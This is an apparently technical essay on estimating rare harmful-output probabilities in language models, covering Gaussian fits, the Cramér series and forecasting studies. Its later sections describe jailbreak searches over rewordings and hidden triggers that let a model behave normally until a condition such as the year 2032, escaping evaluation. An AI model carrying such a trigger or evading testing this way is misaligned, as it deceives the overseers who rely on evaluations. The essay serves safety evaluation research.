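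Several methods often return an estimate of zero, which would have an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced every estimate q with a·q^c + b, fitting the constants a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution. For each token, they used constants fitted to the other tokens, which limits overfitting.

The baseline is the best constant guess, which is the average of the true probabilities. Its loss depends only on how widely the probabilities are spread. If they were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, the loss would be about 2.4, close to the observed values.

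The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The last column gives the typical factor by which the estimate is off, converted from the squared error of the logarithm, which Wu and Hilton also report.

| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers | Typical error factor, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12 |
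| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5 |

The Gaussian fit's loss is only 3% to 5% lower than that of the constant guess, and it is higher on two of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. The decomposition's loss is 32% lower than the constant guess's for the one-layer model and 18% lower for the four-layer model. On the four-layer model, the Gaussian fit beats the decomposition on three of the eight distributions. The decomposition is the best method in one of the 24 combinations, the one-layer model on Spanish tokens.

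None of these methods has a relative error near zero. Even the best is typically off by a factor of five on the four-layer model.

Comparing the methods by model calls is somewhat unfair to the decomposition, which uses the same 65,536 samples for all 256 targets of a distribution. The importance-sampling methods need new samples for each target and also compute gradients.

### Why the Gaussian fit fails

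Wu and Hilton note that much smaller samples would measure μ and σ accurately, so sampling noise does not explain the result. A plausible explanation is that the gap has a different shape for each target token. At x = 5, a skewness of 0.11 changes the tail probability tenfold through the skewness term of the Cramér series. Two tokens at that distance whose skewnesses differ by 0.11 would therefore differ tenfold in probability, and one set of fitted constants for all tokens can't correct for that.

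Neither Wu and Hilton's fits nor their sampling methods include a Cramér-series estimate, which would use each token's own skewness and kurtosis. Their budget of 65,536 samples would have allowed one. For a nearly Gaussian gap, that many samples give a sampling error of about 0.01 in the skewness, which changes the estimate by about 20% at x = 5. The test is therefore evidence against a Gaussian shape at these distances, but it does little to show whether adding a few more cumulants would correct the Gaussian estimate.

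There is some reason to doubt that they would. Suppose the gap is a sum of independent contributions, one from each input token. With at most 34 contributions, x between 4.3 and 6 means an average shift of at least 0.7 standard deviations per contribution. This is the large-deviation regime, where the tail probability depends on the whole rate function. The one-token-at-a-time tilt relies on this additive approximation to choose its samples, and its loss rises from 1.37 with one layer to 1.92 with four. Wu and Hilton attribute the rise to larger models being less linear and having more interactions between tokens, so the additive approximation probably gets worse with depth.

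The decomposition's failure is easier to explain. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, it improved and then levelled off, still performing worse than importance sampling. An uneven split between the two parts stops mattering once there are enough samples, so they attribute the failure to the independence assumption.

### What the test leaves out

Both fits extrapolate from samples of the real activations or logits, whereas Xu proposed carrying a distribution through the network's layers. Gabriel Wu describes them as simplified versions of the layer-by-layer idea in his undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025). The random-network test came closer to Xu's proposal, but its weights were untrained.

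The rare events are also unlike the harmful behaviour people worry about, which would involve long outputs or actions in the world. Anyone worried about a specific token could filter it out, as Wu and Hilton say. The test prompts also consist of independent tokens, unlike real prompts. This matters less for the fits than for the searches. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the paper, points out that both fits would work unchanged on other input distributions.

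They remain more interested in fitted distributions than in searching, even though searching scored better. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A fitted estimate could also provide a new way to train the rare behaviour out of a model, whereas training on the inputs that importance sampling finds is close to ordinary adversarial training. Both arguments are about what better fits might do, and the experiments don't yet support them.

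### A second look at the same benchmark

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the test with the same models and distributions. They object that Wu and Hilton's correction formula needs the true probabilities, which are unknown in real applications. Their own loss function stays finite for estimates of zero, so they could score the methods without first correcting the estimates. It also has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

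Without the correction, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The decomposition never returned zero, but it overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu suspect that this bias comes from outliers in the activations, which are large in a few dimensions and can remain dependent after whitening. Wu and Hilton's correction would have removed much of a consistent upward bias, so their losses mostly reflect how well a method ranks the tokens and how much its errors vary.

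Parulekar and Liu also fitted a distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian to the whitened activations, using an independent Student's t-distribution for each coordinate. To reach the rare region, their method samples points from this distribution, discards those where the target's logit is furthest from being the highest, copies the rest and moves the copies at random. It repeats this until the target has the highest logit, then multiplies the fractions that survived to estimate the probability. If half survive each round, 30 rounds are enough to reach a probability of 10⁻⁹.

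Replacing the t-distribution with a Gaussian, with otherwise matching settings, typically made the loss about five times higher. This is evidence that a Gaussian is the wrong shape for these activations, and it is more direct than the logit gap.

The new method had less bias than the decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which one wins depends on the loss:

- If overestimates and underestimates cost about the same, the new method is better with one and four layers and roughly level with two.
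- If underestimates cost much more, as in the Itakura–Saito loss, the decomposition is better, because its upward bias protects it.

A safety auditor might reasonably prefer the second kind of loss, but a method that scores best because it errs on the safe side hasn't predicted the tail well.

The heavier-tailed fit still treats the whitened coordinates as independent. Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates, especially for hexadecimal inputs, to a mismatch in its tails. The most extreme activations under both this fit and the decomposition may not correspond to any real text.

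The reference probabilities are also noisy. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs about four times in 2³² samples, so the estimate of its probability has a standard error of about 48%. This is small compared with the methods' errors, which vary between tokens by 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, but it makes the comparison less precise for the rarest tokens.

### Larger models and longer outputs

Parulekar and Liu tested nothing larger than the original four-layer transformer, and they say it is unknown whether their findings hold at modern scale. Other recent work covers longer outputs and larger models, but it estimates probabilities by sampling instead of calculating them from the tail of a fitted distribution.

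In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimate how often repeated sampling of a single query would give a harmful answer. Parulekar and Liu describe the method as building unsafe versions of the model by shifting its activations, sampling from those versions, and reweighting the answers back to the original model. The activations help to find the rare event, and the method doesn't rely on an assumed distribution shape, though a bad choice of shift makes the estimate noisier.

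Work on long outputs shows that such a search is hard to guide. The ideal guide would be the probability, after each token, that the output will eventually become harmful. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that, before the first token, this is the probability the search is meant to estimate. Learning the guide from examples is no easier, because an event with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about once in a billion ordinary runs.

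Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of training a guide. They periodically shift the sampling budget towards partial outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event, judging by the model's internal representations. On safety-related tasks with small and modern large models, this was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling. The internal representations evidently carry some information about rare outputs in large models too, but ranking partial outputs with them is much less demanding than getting the tail of the representations' distribution right.

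## Which regime does a catastrophic output of a language model fall in?

A failure that happens once in a billion queries lies 6 standard deviations from the mean on a Gaussian scale. Whether that is a moderate or a large deviation depends on how many effective contributions make up the quantity that decides the failure. With tens of thousands of contributions, the Gaussian estimate needs only a modest correction, but with a few dozen it can easily be wrong by a factor of fifty. If one rare condition can cause the failure by itself, the distance from the mean is almost useless for estimating the probability.

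### Two sources of randomness

A language model's output depends on chance in two ways, because a user sends one of many possible queries and the model then samples its answer token by token. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term elicitation probability for the chance p(q) that a given query q leads to a given behaviour. The failure rate of a deployment is the average of p(q) over the queries it receives.

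An average failure rate of 10⁻⁹ can arise because every query has p(q) = 10⁻⁹, because only one query in a million has p(q) = 10⁻³, or because only one query in a billion produces the failure, but does so every time. In the first case, a tester could in principle find the failure by sampling any query often enough, whereas in the last case the tester would have to try one of the rare queries that produce it.

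Most tests randomize either the input or the sampling of the output, but not both. Wu and Hilton's benchmark always took the model's top token, so only the input was random. Angell and colleagues fixed the request and sampled answers to it. They did this for 313 harmful requests on five safety-trained models, without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training). Llama-3.1-8B's top-token answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of requests. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

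Token sampling looks like a natural place for a theory of sums, because the log-probability of a long answer is a sum over its tokens:

ln P(answer | q) = ln P(token 1 | q) + ln P(token 2 | q, token 1) + …

An answer of 100 tokens has 100 contributions, each of which depends on all the tokens before it. Even if the contributions were independent, x = 6 would require an average shift of 0.6 standard deviations per token, which is in the large-deviation regime.

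Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, measured the distribution of this sum for a small model trained on children's stories. They gave it one prompt, about a rhinoceros, and studied completions of exactly 100 tokens. To reach the tails, they tilted the distribution of completions by exp(−λφ), where φ is either the log-probability or a readability score. They sampled from the tilted distribution by repeatedly cutting a completion at a random point and regenerating the rest. By combining samples from many values of λ, they estimated probability densities orders of magnitude below what 4.2 million ordinary samples could resolve. The distributions of log-probability and readability were both strongly non-Gaussian, which the researchers attributed to correlations between tokens.

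Such a correlation appears in one of their rare completions, where the model starts to spell a name as "Trururu" and then repeats "ru" dozens of times. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, so the whole stretch has high probability under the model although no person would write it. Because these tokens have one cause, counting them as separate contributions would be a mistake.

The log-probability of one catastrophic answer is also lower than the log-probability of a catastrophe, because the probability of a catastrophe is the sum of the probabilities of all catastrophic answers. Instructions for making a poison, for example, can be worded in thousands of ways.

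### From deployment scale to distance

Angell and colleagues point out that a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a 10⁻⁶ probability of a harmful output, produces one harmful output a day on average. Users now send language models billions of queries a day. To expect fewer than one failure in a billion queries, the failure rate must be below 10⁻⁹. If a failure occurs when a Gaussian score exceeds a threshold, that threshold must be at least 6 standard deviations above the mean.

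Stricter targets add little distance. At a billion queries a day, expecting fewer than one failure in a year requires a distance of 6.9 standard deviations, and cutting the chance of even one failure in that year to 1% requires 7.5. We therefore know the distance fairly well before examining the model. The regime depends on the number of contributions, which could be anything from one to millions.

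### A diagnosis in steps

1. Fix the randomness and the score. Decide whether the query, the sampled tokens or both vary, and over what distribution. Then choose a number that crosses a threshold when the failure occurs, such as the log-odds that a classifier assigns to "harmful".
2. Convert the target probability to x. Then measure how far the threshold actually lies from the mean of the score, in standard deviations. If the measured distance is clearly shorter than the target distance, the model probably misses the target already.
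3. Estimate the skewness s and excess kurtosis k of the score, and compute the first two terms of the Cramér series, s·x³/6 and (k − 3s²)·x⁴/24. At x = 6 they are 36·s and 54·(k − 3s²).
4. Ask whether one contribution or one rare condition could carry the score past the threshold alone.
5. Choose a method. If both terms are below about 0.1, the plain Gaussian tail will do. If they are larger but the second is still small, multiply the Gaussian tail by the exponential of their sum. If the second term is near one or above it, a few cumulants are not enough, and one has to sample the tail itself, for instance with tilted inputs or multilevel splitting. If the answer to step 4 is yes, estimate how often the condition occurs and what the model does when it does.

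The procedure does not require n, because the skewness and kurtosis of the score already reflect it. Measuring them is feasible but takes many samples. With a million sampled scores, the sampling error is about 0.09 in the first term and 0.26 in the second, which is small enough to estimate the correction to within about 30%.

Step 1 is hard because the distribution of queries should resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes one way to achieve this, by taking production conversations, resampling the replies with the candidate model and counting the misbehaviour. This gives a rate for a realistic distribution, but only for behaviour common enough to appear in the count.

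The estimated tail also depends on the scale of the score. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gave four open models 30,000 prompts each and scored the answers with a toxicity classifier that outputs a probability between 0 and 1. A standard fit to the highest scores produced a tail index between 0.9 and 1.2. This implies a power law with infinite variance, which is impossible for scores that cannot exceed 1. When the scores were converted to log-odds, the index fell to between −0.18 and 0, which indicates a light tail. The heavy tail was an artefact of squeezing the scores into a bounded range.

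Zhou's pilot run shows how step 3 can go wrong. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to make its tail much heavier, and the fit passed the usual goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank by a factor of 30. Even the larger run gives little evidence about x = 6, because the log-odds fits use only the top 1% of scores, about 300 per model, and these start around 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

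Samples are seldom enough to settle step 4, which requires some knowledge of the mechanism, such as whether a failure continues once it has begun or whether some feature of the input moves the score by several standard deviations at once.

### An illustration at six standard deviations

Suppose a score is a sum of independent, identically distributed contributions, each with skewness 1, and its threshold lies 6 standard deviations above the mean. The table shows the factor by which the true tail probability exceeds the Gaussian approximation. The columns after the first correction also depend on higher cumulants, so they assume that each contribution has a gamma distribution, which has excess kurtosis 1.5 when its skewness is 1.

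| Effective n | x/√n | First term | First two terms | Full rate function | Distance needed for 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| 512 | 0.27 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 160 | 32 | 48 | 6.8 |

The value 512 is the number of activations per token in the small transformers of Wu and Hilton's benchmark, and 50 is the rough estimate for a random network 256 wide. Neither these values nor the skewness of 1 per contribution was measured in a model, and a trained model's values could be far from them.

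With 10,000 contributions, the event is a moderate deviation and one correction term is enough. With 512, the Gaussian estimate is too low by a factor of four, but two correction terms remove nearly all of the error. With 50, the first term makes the estimate too high by a factor of more than three and the second makes it too low, which is typical of the large-deviation regime.

The last column is more reassuring than the others, because a developer who could move the threshold out to 6.8 standard deviations would meet the target even with 50 contributions. The extra margin needed is small, provided that the score really is a sum of this kind.

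### Forecasting from the highest elicitation probabilities

Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation on production models. They used a model trained without refusals to generate 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each query, they computed the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models would give one specific answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

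Their score is ψ = −ln(−ln p), which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ becomes linear in ψ as ψ grows. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. This gives a forecast that −ln p for the riskiest query falls as a power of the number of queries. For example, if the highest p is 10⁻⁶ among 1,000 queries and 10⁻³ among 10,000, it should be about 0.03 among 100,000.

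This assumes a tail that falls exponentially in ψ, which is light but much heavier than a Gaussian's. The baseline is a Gaussian fitted to all the scores and extrapolated. The table gives the average error of both methods in powers of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Exponential tail, top ten scores | Gaussian, all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fraction of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
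| Chance of at least one match in the whole deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gaussian fit underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, and the exponential fit did so 34% of the time. As the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the Gaussian fit's error for the fraction above a threshold rose from 3.3 to 4.0 powers of ten, while the exponential fit's error fell slightly. More queries measure the bulk more precisely, but the bulk seems to be a poor guide to the tail. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the distribution's shape from the effect of the data used, because the exponential fit uses only the highest scores and the Gaussian fit uses all of them.

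An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, so even the better forecast is crude for very small probabilities. It was more accurate in a smaller test closer to real misuse, in which Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers and checked them for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no probability would exceed the highest one in the evaluation set. Results were similar for system prompts that might push a model to choose power-seeking answers in multiple-choice questions.

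The range is short, since one query in 90,000 corresponds to 4.2 Gaussian standard deviations and no forecast in the study covered more than three powers of ten in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries, and that attackers don't adapt to the model.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, looked for conditions under which the forecast is inaccurate. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

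The forecast error has three parts. Random scatter among the top scores affects every model in the same way, and with ten scores it biases the forecast upwards. Curvature in the tail can bias the forecast in either direction. A Gaussian tail, which bends down faster than a straight line, makes it too high, while a tail heavier than exponential makes it too low. The forecast is also too low if deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks.

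### Rare answers to a fixed query

Angell and colleagues don't need to assume a shape for the tail, because they sample answers from an altered, less safe model and reweight them. Their estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The brute-force reference used 10,000 samples, so their smallest estimates, which go down to 5 × 10⁻¹², remain unverified.

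In their method, the altered model may write only the first few tokens before the original model takes over. This can work only if those tokens largely determine the rest, in which case the effective number of contributions, n, may be close to one even for an answer of several hundred tokens.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri compare Qwen 3 4B with a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They mix the two models' logits, with weight α on the original and 1 − α on the altered one, and measure how often the mixture complies with a harmful request. Compliance is common when α is small. Once the compliance rate falls below one half, its logarithm decreases roughly linearly as α rises, and they extend this line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

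The test used harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to separate requests with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 from those with none. The straight line did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. The test measures how well the method ranks requests, not how accurate its estimated probabilities are.

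An approximately straight line is what one would expect if one early decision settles whether the model complies. For a single token with two options, refuse or comply, the log-odds of complying are exactly linear in α, and the log-probability is approximately linear while the probability is small. If compliance instead depended on a Gaussian score that built up over many tokens, mixing the logits would act much like an exponential tilt. The log-probability would then bend downwards as α approached 1, and a straight line would overestimate it. Pernice and Aranguri don't test this explanation, and they warn that the linear trend is empirical and could fail elsewhere.

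### Rare queries and runaway answers

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, study the other source of randomness, the prompt. They draw 40-token prompts from a fixed distribution and estimate how often a model gives an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. Like Parulekar and Liu, they sample in rounds, and in each round they keep the tenth of the prompts that produced the longest answers.

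GPT-OSS-20B normally answered these prompts briefly, with a median of 329 tokens and half of the answers between 231 and 527. A Gaussian fitted to the logarithm of those lengths puts 20,000 tokens 6.7 standard deviations above the mean, with a probability of about 10⁻¹¹, but the measured probability was 1.8%. The model probably reached 20,000 tokens by falling into a state from which it did not stop, rather than by gradually accumulating slightly longer sentences. An effective n computed from ordinary answers therefore describes the wrong mechanism.

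Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lighter but similar tail. One answer in ten exceeded 878 tokens, one in a hundred exceeded 1,719, one in a thousand exceeded 8,118, and one in 3,000 reached 20,000. With an exponential tail, each tenfold drop in probability would add the same number of tokens, but here the second drop added more than seven times as many as the first.

Two caveats are that the prompts are close to random strings and that overlong answers are more a nuisance than a catastrophe. Eshra and colleagues also stress that the rate depends on both the model and the prompt distribution. When they changed the small model that defines the prompts, the estimate for the same target changed by up to a factor of 100.

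None of these studies of larger models measures an effective number of contributions. Anyone with access to a model's scores could easily do so by recording a log-odds score for each of a million realistic queries and computing the skewness and kurtosis of those scores. The results the studies do report are mostly evidence against a Gaussian tail. The reported shapes are exponential for a transformed score, heavier than exponential for answer length, and strongly non-Gaussian for log-probability. Only Zhou's log-odds scores are consistent with a nearly Gaussian shape, and they cover a short range.

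### Many weak influences

The theory of sums fits best when a failure requires many small effects in the same direction. Examples might be a moderation score that depends on hundreds of mildly suspicious words, or an agent that drifts from its instructions over a long task. No single word or step matters much, and the total crosses the failure threshold only when an unusual number of them act in the same direction.

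The diagnosis can work here because ordinary queries contain the same influences as the rare ones, at lower strength, so the skewness and kurtosis of ordinary scores carry information about the tail. But the influences usually share causes, such as the topic or the user's mood, which reduces the effective number of independent influences. Comparing the Cramér terms with the observed rise in the correction from 2 to 4 standard deviations is an easy check that they are about right, though Tsirelson's example shows that such agreement can fail further into the tail.

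### A jailbreak found by search

An attacker doesn't draw queries at random. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the simplest example, a technique that fails in thousands of attempts but may succeed after a million. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶, the chance of at least one success is 0.1% in a thousand attempts and 63% in a million.

Searching over rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times, without trying to make the rewrites adversarial. For a question on spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst of the 25 rewrites. These probabilities correspond to Gaussian tails starting 5.2 and 0.6 standard deviations from the mean.

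To move a sum of n contributions by 6 standard deviations, an attacker has to shift each contribution by an average of 6/√n of its own standard deviations. That is 0.85 with 50 contributions but only 0.06 with 10,000. So the large n that makes the Gaussian tail trustworthy for random queries also makes the threshold easier to reach on purpose, at least for an attacker who can influence many contributions at once.

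The probability under ordinary use therefore tells us little about this kind of failure. The important quantity is how much effort a search takes, and the forecasts of Jones and colleagues can help with part of that. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. Always choosing the more common winner would have been right 54% of the time.

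Searching for failures also works better when they cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this to measure the rate of ordinary mistakes on easy benchmarks. Its method learns which regions of the input produce errors, samples mostly from those regions and reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It reaches relative standard errors of about 1% for error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, which are still only 3 to 4 standard deviations out on a Gaussian.

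### A behaviour set off by a rare trigger

Suppose a fraction ε of queries contains a trigger, and the model fails with probability r when it sees one. Then the failure rate is

P = (1 − ε)·P(failure without the trigger) + ε·r

With ε = 10⁻⁸ and r = 1, the rate is at least 10⁻⁸, however far the ordinary scores lie from the threshold. Schwarzer and Niekum work through a case of this size. If a trigger occurs once in a hundred million prompts, an evaluation set of a million prompts has a 99% chance of missing it, while a deployment of ten billion prompts would contain it about a hundred times. When the evaluation set misses the trigger, the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of its scores are exactly those of a model without the trigger.

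No extrapolation from the bulk can detect such a failure, whether it uses a Gaussian, a Cramér series or the straight line of Jones and colleagues. Direct sampling does no better unless the sample is enormous, since ruling out a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence takes about three billion queries without a failure.

Schwarzer and Niekum recommend changing the model instead of the forecaster. They fine-tune it so that the highest scores on a small set of inputs predict the highest scores on a large one, and they block updates that would raise any score. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training against the risk directly. But the training signal comes from rare inputs in a large training set, so the fine-tuning would probably not remove a trigger missing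 from that set.

The hardest triggers have probability zero among today's queries. *Low probability estimation* records an example of Jacob Hilton's in which a model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Any query logged before then would come from the wrong distribution. A search over inputs might still find the trigger if the model's scores rise a little as the date gets closer, but if the model checks for an exact condition, there is no gradual rise for the search to follow.
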